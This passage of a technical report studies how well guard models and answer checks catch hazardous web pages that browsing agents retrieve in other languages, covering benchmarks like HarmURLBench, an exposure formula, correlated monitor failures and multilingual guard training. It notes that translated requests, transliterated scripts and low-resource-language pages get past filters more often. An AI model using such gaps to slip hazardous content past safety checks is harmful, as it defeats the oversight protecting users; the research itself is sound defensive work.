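None of this work measures whether a model has understood a page. The tracing methods satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts Lindsey and colleagues tried, most of them short, and the multilingual experiments covered three languages with abundant text. Shared features for "small" do not establish that a model can follow a dosage table in Amharic. Safeguards also may not carry over between languages even when concepts do. In the small models that Oppong and colleagues studied, harmful requests in Swahili or Twi barely activated the refusal mechanism. An assessor should use oracle accuracy to judge whether an agent understands a language. The interpretability work is useful mainly because it makes high accuracy in an untested language less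 surprising.

### How much technical text each language holds

The agent can only find pages that someone has published. Low-resource languages have few web pages, and only a small share of those are technical.

Most scientific publishing is in English, but a large body of text is in other languages. Pradier, Céspedes and Larivière (2025), in *A smack of all neighbouring languages*, analysed about 88 million publications from 1990 to 2023. English's share of papers in the Dimensions database fell from 93.9% in 1990 to 85.5% in 2023. Dimensions lists nearly 5 million English papers for 2023, which implies about 850,000 in other languages that year. Indonesian rose from almost none in 1990 to 2.7% of the total in 2023, or roughly 157,000 papers, partly because a 2014 decree required Indonesian universities to make their scientific publications openly available. Spanish and Portuguese have also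 grown, while French has fallen to about 1%.

Almost all the indexed papers in the natural sciences and engineering are in English, and the share is somewhat lower in medicine. These fields are the most relevant to a filter for biological or chemical hazards, so the overall English share of 85.5% probably understates how much of the relevant literature is in English.

For some of the largest languages, by contrast, the counts are too low. Pradier and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds on the diversity of scientific languages, because one of their two databases often labels non-English papers as English. The mislabeling is especially bad for Chinese, Korean and Russian, and they decline to draw firm conclusions about countries that use those languages. The databases also leave out many local journals, and much of the technical text in books, theses, manuals and government bulletins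 is not in any index of papers. The true amount of technical text in Chinese and Russian is therefore likely to be much larger than these counts suggest.

For many low-resource languages, the local scientific literature is in English. Researchers in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and India publish almost exclusively in English, according to Pradier and colleagues. A guard may have very poor recall in Yoruba or Zulu, but there are few research papers in those languages for it to miss. Recall in Chinese or Russian may be better but still well below the English level, and these languages have extensive technical literatures that agents find more easily. Testing only the languages with the fewest resources, as many jailbreak studies do, could leave out most of the pages that matter.

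Machine translation complicates this picture because anyone can now produce a Zulu version of an English page. Such a copy adds no new information to the web, and a poor one may garble quantities and technical terms, but a filter that recognises the original may still miss the copy. In Cross-lingual BrowseComp-Plus, all the supporting documents outside the English group are machine translations, so its oracle results apply more directly to machine-translated pages than to pages that native speakers wrote. It helps to count original and translated technical pages separately when assessing what is available in a language, because a language with little original technical writing may have a lot of translated text, and the amount can change quickly.

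For an agent already in use, the developer's logs measure the supply of foreign-language pages more directly than any survey of the web. The developer can run a language detector over the pages the agent opens and the results it leaves unopened to see which languages the filter has to handle. The developer should count technical questions separately, since travel and shopping queries will otherwise dominate the count.

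## Carrying the evidence over from prompts to retrieved documents

No published study appears to have measured how a retrieval filter's recall on hazardous pages varies across languages. The guard-model evaluations cover requests and chatbot answers, the jailbreak studies cover refusals, and the tests of browsing agents use harmless questions. The case for a gap between languages therefore rests on inference. A guard that misses more harmful prompts in Hindi than in English should also miss more harmful pages in Hindi, and an agent that understands those pages should pass on their contents. Both inferences could fail. A page is a different kind of text from a prompt, and blocking a page achieves little if the model already knows its contents.

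### A page filter tested in English

The closest measurement covers only English pages. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) matched 1,405 web pages to 320 harmful requests from HarmBench. They named this test set HarmURLBench and built a framework around it called AgentReveal. GPT-4 rated each page's stance towards its request on a five-point scale, from 1 for pages that oppose the request, such as safety warnings, to 5 for enabling pages, which directly provide the requested content.

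Nawal and colleagues then ran Meta's Llama Guard 3 on the pages at both ends of the scale. They gave the guard the harmful request alone, the page alone, or both. In a further run, they replaced the harmful request with a neutral request to summarise the page.

| Text given to the guard | Flagged, enabling pages | Flagged, opposing pages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 97.3% | 96.8% |
| Page alone | 53.7% | 37.0% |
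| Harmful request with page | 88.9% | 83.3% |
| Neutral request with page | 42.2% | 27.4% |

The guard caught nearly every harmful request but only about half of the enabling pages, a drop of 44 points with no change of language. That drop is more than twice HaloGuard's gap between Hindi and English. A filter's recall on prompts is therefore a poor guide to its recall on pages, even in English.

The bottom row most closely matches an agent answering an innocent-looking request. Adding the neutral request made the guard less likely to flag an enabling page than when it was given the page alone. An openly harmful request made it more likely to flag the page, because the guard was reacting mostly to the request. Lenin and colleagues found signs of the same problem in HaloGuard, where retraining helped most on two English tests made up mostly of harmless answers to harmful-sounding requests.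 If a filter receives both the request and the page, an assessor who tests it with openly harmful English requests will probably get high detection rates whatever language the pages are in, and learn little about the pages.

How the developer presents a page to the guard also matters. In a separate test on a slightly larger pool, Llama Guard 3 flagged 124 of 315 enabling pages (39.4%), compared with about 159 of 296 in the test above. Adding 19 pages can't reduce the number flagged, so the difference in set-up probably explains the drop.

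Both figures are imperfect measures of recall because HarmURLBench labels a page only in relation to a request. Eighty of the 296 enabling pages belong to requests for copyrighted text, and a page of song lyrics, for example, is not dangerous in itself. Another 42 belong to requests about chemical or biological harm, but Nawal and colleagues give no separate detection rate for them.

### How a page differs from a translated prompt

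A harmful prompt usually reveals what the user wants to do. A page on the same subject may only explain how something works, in the tone of a manual or an encyclopedia, which lowers a classifier's recall. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, asked five open models 346 harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia, with and without supporting documents, and had three guard models judge the replies. Across all conditions, about 24% of the replies gave the correct answer, but two or more of the guards flagged only 17%. Many of the correct replies that the guards did not flag described historical events or non-violent crimes.

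The share of replies that the three guards flagged also varied by subject. ShieldGemma, from Google, flagged 33% of the replies about chemical weapons and 4% of those about cyberattacks, while Llama Guard 3 flagged 16% and 24%. An assessor therefore needs results for the subject being assessed as well as for the language.

The lack of stated intent in web pages may reduce a guard's recall more in English than in other languages, because a guard tuned on English prompts probably relies on English ways of expressing a harmful aim. The gap between languages would then be smaller for pages than for prompts, although recall would be lower for pages both in English and in other languages. Joshi and colleagues' results for NVIDIA's English-centred guard fit this account, since its performance in Japanese fell less on answers than on prompts.

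A page's length could raise or lower a guard's recall. A long page gives the guard more clues than a one-line request, but it can also surround a dangerous paragraph with a lot of ordinary text. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite earlier work in which language models identified harmful content less reliably in long inputs. Some pages also exceed a guard's input limit. If the developer truncates them, the guard will receive less of a page in a language that needs more tokens for the same text.

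The alternative is to split the page into chunks and block it if the guard flags any of them. Suppose a hypothetical page has 20 chunks, three of them hazardous, and the guard catches each hazardous chunk with probability 0.8 in English and 0.4 in a language it reads poorly. If its errors were independent, it would block the English page with probability 1 − 0.2³, or 0.99, and the other page with probability 1 − 0.6³, or 0.78. Splitting would narrow the gap from 40 percentage points to 21. In practice the gain will be smaller, because a guard that misses one chunk of a Mongolian protocol will often miss the next for the same reason.

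False alarms add up in the same way. At a false positive rate of 2% per chunk, the guard would wrongly block 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%, of harmless 20-chunk pages. To block only 2% of those pages, the rate would have to be about 0.1% per chunk, and the higher threshold this requires would reduce recall again. Splitting a page can also separate a list of quantities from the sentence that names the substance, leaving two chunks that both look harmless.

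Guards should have lower recall on natively written text than on machine-translated text. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), which introduces an Albanian test set, cites collections of abusive language in Levantine Arabic and Turkish as evidence that the wording of harmful text varies between cultures. Guards trained on machine-translated examples have little exposure to that wording, although this probably matters less for technical pages than for insults.

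English terms, formulas and citations in a foreign-language page should raise recall but also cause more false alarms. Llama Guard 3 flagged 37% of the pages that opposed a harmful request but only 0.4% of 488 ordinary pages from a trivia test, which shows how much the subject alone can affect its verdicts. Comparing a guard's verdicts on foreign-language pages with and without their English terms would show how much it relies on them.

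Finally, some pages, such as a veterinary bulletin, may be harmful only in light of the request. A filter that checks only the page can't distinguish a poisoner's use from a historian's, so recall on such pages will be low in every language. Giving the filter the request helps only when the request reveals the user's aim, and then the request check would probably have caught the request anyway.

### How harmless text affects a guard's verdict

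Retrieved pages often contain mostly harmless text. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how harmless text affects guard models. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model documents to draw on when it answers. The study attached the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia to each of 6,795 harmful requests and counted how often a guard's verdict on the request changed. It repeated the test on 54,179 answers from eight models. The guards were three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

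On average, the passages changed 10.9% of the verdicts on requests, ranging from 3% to 24% across guards. In 72% of these changes, a correct verdict became a wrong one, and the average miss rate rose by 7.3 percentage points. The passages also changed 8.4% of the verdicts on answers. She et al. labelled 150 of those changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

The verdicts tended to change to "safe". For harmless requests, the passages changed about 14% of verdicts, mostly by correcting false alarms. One passage caused much of the effect, and adding more made only a modest difference. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, though less often for most guards, which suggests that neither the length of the added text nor its relevance is the main cause. She et al. suggest that guards may associate informative prose with safe content.

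If that is right, a dangerous paragraph in an encyclopedic article will be hard to catch in English, and harder in a language where harmful text already scores close to the threshold. This is an inference, because the guards in this experiment classified only requests and answers, not the pages themselves, and all the text was in English.

The results apply more directly to the answer check. Some developers may show this guard the retrieved pages as context for the answer. In the English-to-English case, the guard would then receive an English answer with foreign-language text, which She and colleagues did not test. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the number of changed verdicts on answers. On requests, however, in four of the five guards it increased the proportion of changes that were for the worse.

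A guard's stability on requests also did not predict its stability on answers. The smaller gpt-oss model was the second most stable of the five on requests and the least stable on answers. A developer therefore can't use a ranking based on prompts to choose a page filter.

### What happens when only the page is in another language

A later experiment by the HarmURLBench team reproduces the situation in which a user asks in English, the page is in another language and the answer is usually in English. For *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) used GPT-5.4 to translate the 296 enabling pages into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo and Swahili. Each model received a harmful request in English with the page's address and could open the page or decline. GPT-4o then judged the answers. No guard model classified the pages, so the experiment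 tests how the underlying models behave, not how well a filter works.

The table shows the share of answers that were harmful after the model opened the page. The four open models have 3 to 14 billion parameters. The commercial models are GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind the current generation.

| Models | English page | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo | Swahili |
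|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four open models | 64.3% | 60.3% | 62.4% | 61.7% | 69.1% |
| Four commercial models | 46.5% | 43.2% | 47.9% | 39.7% | 42.9% |

Translating the page lowered the average by only 0.9 points for the open models and 3.1 points for the commercial ones. Translating the request and leaving the page in English had a much larger effect. The commercial models' rate of harmful answers rose from 46.5% to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi, and to 60.7% in four languages with less web text. In those four languages, the models also opened the page 70.9% of the time, compared with 39.1% in English.

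The jailbreak studies therefore describe an effect of the request's language. Their high attack success rates in Zulu do not imply that a Zulu page will weaken a model's refusal of an English request. But a foreign-language page doesn't offer much protection either, since the models gave harmful answers about as often with those pages as with English ones.

Although the average stayed stable, the way the commercial models avoided giving harmful answers changed. Refusals fell from 49.1% of their answers to 43.2%, while in another 9.0% of answers to translated pages the models cited difficulty with the language. A model that reads Igbo better would have less reason to cite that difficulty, and might give harmful answers in some of those cases.

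The open models gave harmful answers nearly as often with Igbo pages as with English ones. This is surprising because, when Nawal and colleagues asked these models to summarise Igbo requests in English, the models identified the goal only 10% of the time. Long pages contain more clues than short requests, but the models probably took little from the Igbo text and supplied most of the harmful content themselves. Running the models without a page would have tested this, but the experiment did not include that condition.

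Script had a large effect on requests too. When the researchers wrote the Hindi and Chinese requests in Latin letters, the commercial models opened the page in 70% and 74% of cases, up from about 44% in the languages' usual scripts. The guard models tested on hate speech also performed badly on Latin-script Hindi, so a filter may have similar trouble with pages written that way.

The judging process provides a small test of a classifier on longer foreign text. GPT-4o judged 163 answers in Igbo and then in English translation, and marked 46.6% as harmful in Igbo and 57.1% in English. If the English verdicts are correct, it missed 31 of 93 harmful answers in Igbo, or a third, even though it was also given the harmful request. The equivalent figure in Swahili was 18 of 87, or 21%. Most disagreements were over borderline answers, and disagreements were much less common when only the more severe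 scores counted as harmful.

A second comparison showed almost no loss. GPT-4.1 translated 1,448 answers that the commercial models had written in the four languages, and GPT-4o gave the same verdict on the original and the translation about 95% of the time in each language. The losses in the first comparison could come from the different translation software or from clumsy writing by the weaker models. Together, the two results suggest that a large model can classify competent Igbo prose fairly well when it is given the request, but they don't show how a small guard model would perform when given only a page.

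### Whether the harm comes from the page or the model

A page filter can only remove what the page contributes. In the HarmURLBench experiments, Nawal and colleagues scored answers from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Eight open models averaged 1.80 with no page, 2.25 with an opposing page and 2.91 with an enabling page, so even warnings made them more compliant. The paper reports the rise from 1.80 to 2.25 as 25%, but percentages mean little on a scale that starts at 1. The corresponding rise was under 0.1 points for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With pages on unrelated subjects, the open models averaged 1.72, so the subject of the page caused the increase.

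Nawal and colleagues examined cases in which a warning page had made a Qwen model's answer more harmful. Their results, from two models, suggest that the harmful content came more from the models than from the pages. The pages scored about 2 on the harm scale, while the answers scored over 4. In one case, a model that had refused to write a bomb threat wrote one after reading a page about evacuating a building. Among the clearest cases, between 79% and 91% of the answers were closer in vocabulary to what the same model wrote with its refusals disabled than to the page. That comparison covers only 25 answers.

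The wording of the page strongly affected whether the model refused. The smaller Qwen model's probability of starting with a typical refusal word was 0.83 with no page and 0.18 with the warning page. The probability rose to 0.65 when neutral placeholders replaced the words associated with the harmful subject. The original warning page had made the model less likely to refuse, and the model then supplied the harmful details.

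This finding applies to warning pages, which were chosen because they contain no harmful instructions, so the harmful details in the answers had to come from somewhere other than the pages. It does not show that models ignore instructions when a page contains them, and all eight open models gave more harmful answers with enabling pages than with opposing ones.

RAG-Safety-Bench separates the two sources more clearly. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested each question under four conditions and checked whether the reply contained the specific harmful answer. The averages below weight the five models equally.

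| Documents supplied | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 6.4–26.0% |
| A set including one with the answer | 66.2% | 41.0–90.7% |
| On the subject, but without the answer | 12.4% | 4.3–18.8% |
| On unrelated, harmless subjects | 1.7% | 0.3–3.2% |

The answers to these questions came mainly from the document. A perfect filter that removed the document with the answer but left related ones would have cut accuracy from about 66% to 12%. Some models' refusals also limited harmful answers. When given the right document, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B answered only 41% of the harmful questions, compared with around 90% of the harmless ones.

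Related documents without the answer did not generally make replies more harmful. This conflicts less with the HarmURLBench result than it seems to, because the three models tested in both studies behaved similarly. Qwen2.5-7B became clearly more harmful in both, while Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B showed little or no increase in either. Half of the open models in the HarmURLBench study were versions of Qwen, and the other four had an average rise of only 0.20 points with warning pages. The tasks also differ. HarmBench includes requests for threats and disinformation, which a fluent model can write from memory once it stops refusing. The requests in RAG-Safety-Bench are for particular facts, so a model that stops refusing may still be unable to answer if the related page lacks them.

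The value of a page filter therefore depends on what the model already knows. If the model can produce the harmful content from memory, blocking pages stops little, and a harmless page on the same subject may still weaken its refusals. If developers have removed the knowledge from the model, as in *Deep Ignorance*, the model has to get it from pages, so every page the filter misses matters. A filter can also matter a great deal for a model with ordinary training, because it still lacks many specific details. In RAG-Safety-Bench, a document containing the answer roughly quadrupled the accuracy of models with ordinary training.

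This distinction helps rank foreign-language pages by risk. A Mongolian translation of a well-known English article adds little for a model that has learned the original. A local technical bulletin that exists in no other language could add much more, especially if that language is low-resource, because the model is then less likely to have learned the bulletin's contents.

An answer check works on harmful content from either source. When Nawal and colleagues applied Llama Guard 3 to the open models' answers, the share of harmful answers that got through fell from 46.4% to 5.1%, but the guard also had a false positive rate of 21% to 25%. The drop is encouraging for agents that answer in English, though the guard was given the request along with the answer, and the request was openly harmful.

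The same limitation affects all the experiments on models' answers to harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged 97% of the HarmURLBench requests when given the request alone, so a request check would have stopped most of them before the agent opened a page. The researchers also supplied the documents or their addresses in most of these tests. None of the experiments shows how often an innocent-looking request leads an agent to find a hazardous foreign page and report its contents.

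### Which findings carry over

The table shows how far each finding applies to hazardous pages that an agent retrieves in another language.

| Finding | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can answer in English from foreign-language documents | Yes | The tests used retrieved documents, although the subjects were harmless and the documents were machine translations |
| Models can use information from a page that they did not learn in training | Yes | Two English studies found this, and agents' high oracle accuracy suggests that it holds in other languages |
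| Guards miss more harmful text in some languages than in English | In part | English-centred training should affect pages too, but length, missing intent and English terms could change the size of the gap |
| Guards' recall on chatbot answers | In part | Answers explain things, as pages do, but they are usually shorter and the guard often sees the request as well |
| Harmless text shifts guards' verdicts towards "safe" | In part | Pages mix harmless and hazardous text, but the guards in the test judged English requests and answers |
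| Pages on a harmful subject weaken refusals, even if they are warnings | In part | The effect was strong in some Qwen models and slight or absent in several others, and the warning pages were all in English |
| Guards' recall on prompts | No | In English, Llama Guard 3 flagged 97% of harmful requests but only 39% to 54% of enabling pages |
| Rankings of guards on prompts | No | The order changed when the same guards judged answers |
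| Attack success rates for requests in low-resource languages | No | Translating the request made models' answers more harmful in several groups of models, but translating only the page had no consistent effect |

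## Estimating the exposure for a given system

An agent's exposure in a language is the chance that a particular piece of hazardous material reaches the user through a page in that language. Five things have to happen for this, so the exposure is a product of five rates:

exposure = S × F × M × U × A

| Rate | What has to happen | Where an assessor would get the number |
|---|---|---|
| S, supply | The material exists on a page in the language | Counts of technical pages by language, from the agent's logs or a search index |
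| F, finding | The agent's searches bring up the page | Evidence recall on harmless questions |
| M, filter misses | The retrieval filter lets the page through | The guard model's miss rate on pages in the language |
| U, use | The underlying model extracts the content and puts it into English | Oracle accuracy |
| A, answer-check misses | The answer check passes the result | The guard model's miss rate on English answers |

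A system without a retrieval filter has M = 1.

The product of the rates is exact if the assessor measures each rate only on cases that got past the earlier stages. Nawal and colleagues did this for two stages by counting harmful answers only where the model had opened the page. They found that four commercial models opened the page and gave a harmful answer for 17.7% of openly harmful English requests. Most published rates come from separate tests, and multiplying those assumes that the stages fail independently. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says the same condition applies to layered filters in general.

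The formula leaves out the request check and the agent's decision to open a page, because a harmless-looking request will usually pass both. The same four models opened the page for 95.5% of harmless English requests to summarise it. Openly harmful requests need an extra factor to account for these two steps. When given no address, the models tried to fetch a page for 14.9% of the harmful English requests, and for 1.6% once requests for copyrighted text were excluded.

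### Five languages compared

Lu and colleagues measured the finding and use rates below for Qwen3.6. Joshi and colleagues measured the filter misses for the English-centred Nemotron guard on XSafety. Five languages appear in both sets of results: English, German, French, Chinese and Japanese.

The comparison assumes that supply and answer-check misses are equal across languages, so the table shows only F × M × U. The assumption about supply is only a simplification. The assumption about answer-check misses is a reasonable starting point, because the commercial models in the experiments by Nawal and colleagues still wrote about 95% to 97% of their answers in English when only the page was in another language.

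| Language | F | M | U | Product | Product with adjusted M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.492 | 0.299 | 0.929 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| German | 0.370 | 0.817 | 0.942 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| French | 0.352 | 0.799 | 0.971 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Chinese | 0.279 | 0.756 | 0.914 | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Japanese | 0.123 | 0.888 | 0.739 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Japanese has the lowest exposure, even though the filter performs worst in it, because Qwen3.6 seldom finds the Japanese pages and has more trouble using them. German has twice the exposure of English because, although the agent finds fewer German pages, the filter misses nearly three times as large a share of harmful prompts in German as in English.

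The last column allows for the probable labelling fault in XSafety by assuming that recall falls in proportion to the number of prompts the guard flagged. The guard flagged about 512 prompts in German and 909 in English, so its German recall becomes 0.701 × 512/909, or 0.39, instead of 0.18. German and French still rank above English, but Chinese falls slightly below it.

Lu and colleagues also report how often Qwen3.6 answered correctly when it had to search for itself, which gives a check on F × U. In English, F × U predicts 46% and the agent scored 43%. In Japanese, it predicts 9% and the agent scored 4%, or three questions out of 69. Using the measured accuracy would halve the Japanese exposure to 0.04 and barely change the English one. But it could understate exposure, since a user may need only one hazardous page.

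The low Japanese figure also depends on the agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's finding rates (0.40 in Japanese and 0.75 in English) and everything else unchanged, the product is 0.26 in Japanese and 0.21 in English. With the adjusted misses, it is 0.22 in Japanese and 0.21 in English. Lu and colleagues give no oracle accuracy for DeepSeek, so this calculation uses Qwen3.6's.

### Reading several pages

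The product describes a single page. If an agent opens several hazardous pages on a subject, the filter can fail on any of them, and one failure may be enough. If the filter misses each page independently with probability m, the chance that at least one of n hazardous pages gets through is 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0-Poly has a miss rate of 4.6% in English and 22.2% in Hindi. If an agent retrieves five hazardous pages, the chance that the guard misses at least one is 1 − 0.954⁵, or 21%, in English and 1 − 0.778⁵, or about 71%, in Hindi. With twenty pages, the English figure rises to 61%. An agent could plausibly retrieve that many where hazardous material is plentiful, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran about 35 searches per question in the cross-lingual test. However, the miss rates come from chatbot answers, and Lenin and colleagues place retrieved documents outside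 the guard's scope.

If the user needs all of several pages, the gap between languages widens with each page. The chance that three particular pages all get past the classifier is m³, about 0.01% in English and 1.1% in Hindi. The Hindi rate is about five times the English rate for a single page, but over a hundred times for all three.

Real misses are correlated, because pages on the same subject share vocabulary, style and sometimes whole passages. Suppose the guard misses 40% of Hindi pages on half of all subjects and 4.4% on the other half. The average is still 22.2%, but the chance that at least one of five pages on a subject gets through is 56%, compared with 71% with independent misses. If the guard missed every page on 22.2% of subjects and none on the rest, that chance would be 22.2% however many pages the agent read, and the chance that three needed pages all get through would rise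 from 1.1% to 22.2%. An assessor can avoid guessing the correlation by grouping test pages by question and counting the questions for which enough pages get through.

### When the checks miss the same things

Exposure also depends on whether different checks tend to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which layered protections reach a failure probability of one in ten billion, assuming the layers fail independently. Real systems fall short of this, and *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites a result by Eckhardt and Lee that explains why. Even independently developed programs tend to fail together if some cases are harder than others. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that 15 of 21 pairs of safety monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors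 were independent.

If a browsing agent's filter misses a hazardous page, the answer check is probably more likely to miss the resulting answer when the page is in English than when it is in another language. Suppose the guard that filters pages misses 30 of 100 hazardous pages in English and 82 of 100 in German. The 30 English pages got through because the guard has trouble recognising their content. If the same guard also checks the agent's output, it will probably miss many of the answers based on these pages. Of the 82 German pages, perhaps 30 are equally hard to recognise and the other 52 got through only because they were in German. Once the agent has put the hazardous content of those 52 into English, the answer check has a good chance of catching it.

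In the extreme case, the answer check would miss the same 30 in both languages, cancelling the filter's language gap. Treating answer-check misses as equal therefore probably exaggerates German exposure relative to English. This reasoning depends on the answer keeping the features that make a page recognisable, which a short summary may not do. No published test has measured answer-check misses separately by language for pages that got past a filter.

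### What the example cannot establish

The products are not estimates of real-world risk, because they combine different benchmarks, with different questions for each language and a single run per agent. The choice of test set can also change the conclusion. On MultiJail, the same Nemotron guard missed 8% of harmful prompts in English and 45% in Chinese. Using those figures, Chinese exposure is about three times the English level, whereas using the adjusted XSafety figures, it is slightly below the English level.

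The estimate also uses miss rates measured on prompts in place of miss rates on pages. Guards tend to miss a larger share of pages than of prompts. Because a miss rate cannot exceed 1, switching to page miss rates could multiply the product by up to 3.3 for English but by no more than 1.13 for Japanese. The gap between English and the other languages could therefore shrink considerably, even as exposure rose in all of them.

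The use rate is based on harmless evidence instead of hazardous evidence, so it does not account for refusals or difficult technical vocabulary. The questions were all in English, which gave the agent little reason to search in other languages. An agent that did so might find more.

The comparison includes no low-resource language, because XSafety covers none of the four African languages that Lu and colleagues tested. Assuming that the filter misses everything still gives a ceiling for each of them. For Qwen3.6, F × U is then 0.21 in Swahili, 0.18 in Wolof, 0.14 in Yoruba and 0.10 in Zulu. With DeepSeek's finding rates, the ceilings rise to between 0.27 in Zulu and 0.46 in Swahili. These ceilings apply to one page at a time and, like the table, leave out supply.

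### Which rate to measure first

Doubling any of the five rates doubles the exposure, so the rate to measure first is the one the assessor knows least about. For Chinese pages and English answers, the table gives a low and a high published figure for each of four rates.

| Rate | Low | High | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | 0.29% (Qwen3.6, weakest search tool) | 56.9% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, strongest search tool) | 196 |
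| Filter misses | 7.3% (multilingual Nemotron guard, MultiJail) | 78.9% (Llama Guard 4, XSafety) | 11 |
| Use | 77.1% (GPT-OSS-120B) | 91.4% (Qwen3.6) | 1.2 |
| Answer-check misses | 4.6% (HaloGuard 2.0-Poly, PolyGuardPrompts) | 30.1% (HaloGuard 2.0, WildGuardTest) | 6.5 |

Supply may vary even more between languages. Nawal and colleagues report that mC4, a multilingual collection of web pages, contains 2,733 billion tokens in English, 39 billion in Chinese, 1 billion in Swahili and 0.09 billion in Igbo. Suppose some material appears equally often per billion tokens in every language, and English has 100 copies. The expected number of copies is then 1.4 in Chinese, 0.04 in Swahili and 0.003 in Igbo. If copies occur at random, the chance of at least one is 76% in Chinese, 3.6% in Swahili and 0.3% in Igbo. Igbo exposure would then be tiny whatever the filter's recall. The assumption of equal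 frequency fails for local material, such as a veterinary bulletin that exists only in the language of the country that issued it.

The assessor should therefore start with supply and finding, using the agent's logs to measure their combined effect. If the agent almost never opens technical pages in a language, exposure there is low for now, and the assessor can move on to another language. But a low count may only mean that users have not yet asked the relevant questions, so it helps to also test the agent with harmless technical questions whose answers are in that language.

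The next step is to estimate the filter's miss rate. Precision matters most for strong filters, including those that perform only slightly differently across languages. If recall is around 20%, an error of five percentage points changes the estimated exposure by about 6%, and the assessor could assume that the filter misses everything. If recall is 95%, the same error could double the estimate.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) reports that, across five small general-purpose models acting as guards, recall fell by an average of only 0.7 points in high-resource languages and 0.9 points in low-resource ones, which included Swahili and Amharic. A one-point loss raises exposure by a tenth if the guard misses 10% in English, but doubles it if the guard misses only 1%. In the first case, differences in supply, finding and use would largely determine which languages are most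 exposed.

Measuring the use rate can usually wait, because it varies little among capable models and setting it to 1 overstates exposure by only about a third even for Qwen3.6 in Japanese. Answer-check misses matter more for the absolute level of exposure than for comparing languages, unless the agent often answers in the language of the page. The most useful test cases for the answer check are answers based on pages that the retrieval filter missed.

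## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A developer can lower the retrieval filter's miss rate by training the guard model in more languages, translating pages before the guard classifies them, or classifying the underlying model's activations instead of the text. The developer can also leave the filter as it is and rely on the answer check, or hold back pages in languages where nobody has measured the filter's recall. Researchers have tested the first three remedies mainly on prompts and short posts, so their effect on web pages is largely inferred.

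### Training the guard in more languages

NVIDIA's multilingual training cut its guard's miss rate on Chinese MultiJail prompts from 45.1% to 7.3%. If the other rates stayed the same, this would reduce Chinese exposure to about a sixth of its former level.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the report on HaloGuard 2.0's predecessor, describes how this training can go wrong. Its developers first translated only harmful English prompts, so non-Latin scripts correlated with harm in the resulting data. The guard then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty.

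The developers then changed the procedure. For each narrow type of harm, a language model wrote a harmful prompt and a harmless one on the same topic with much of the same vocabulary, such as a question about committing arson and one about investigating it. Other models translated both into 46 languages besides English. Automatic checks removed refusals, repetitive gibberish and translations that had softened the harmful request. Finally, the developers capped how much each language contributed, because a large number of harmless translated examples in an earlier build had lowered recall in English.

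The quality checks worked worst in the languages where they were most needed. In an Amharic trial, the model that checked for softened requests rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. The developers switched this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

The table shows the error rates on prompts for the two sizes of HaloGuard 1.0.

| Language group | Misses, 0.8B | False positives, 0.8B | Misses, 4B | False positives, 4B |
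|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European and Semitic | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic-script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

The balanced data seems to have removed the general bias against non-Latin scripts, since the guard flags harmless Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic prompts about as often as English ones. But it still flags most harmless prompts in the last two groups. Its low miss rates there are not very reassuring, because a guard that flags nearly everything will catch most harmful prompts even if it can't tell them from harmless ones.

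These groups probably include fewer languages than their names imply. The published averages match the table if its rows cover the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts. In that case, "Indic" is Hindi alone and "Southeast Asian" is Thai alone. The table has no row for the seven African languages in the training data.

The developers' figures don't support their explanation that the false positives come from a shortage of harmful examples in the two groups. Harmful examples make up 28.7% of the Indic data and 30.1% of the Southeast Asian data, but only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the guard does much better. Without a known cause, it is hard to predict which other languages have the same problem.

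In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tried to avoid collecting data in every language. They translated MultiJail into 100 languages and passed the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual model that turns text into vectors. They averaged the vectors for each language and grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters. They then trained a guard on 13 widely used languages, one or two from each cluster, and relied on the training carrying over to the other languages.

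Across six test sets, the larger CREST model had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages it was not trained on, including Hausa, Pashto and Georgian. A separate experiment suggests that training on a related language can replace training on the target language. A model trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, compared with 85.6 for a model trained on Sindhi.

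The averages are inflated because some of the test sets contain only harmful requests, so a guard can't lose points for false alarms on them. JailbreakBench has equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so a program that flagged everything would have an F1 of 66.7. On this test set, the smaller CREST model scored 67.0 in Pashto, 66.4 in Hausa and 62.4 in Thai. The larger one scored 71.5 in Hausa and 68.6 in Thai, compared with 78.1 in English.

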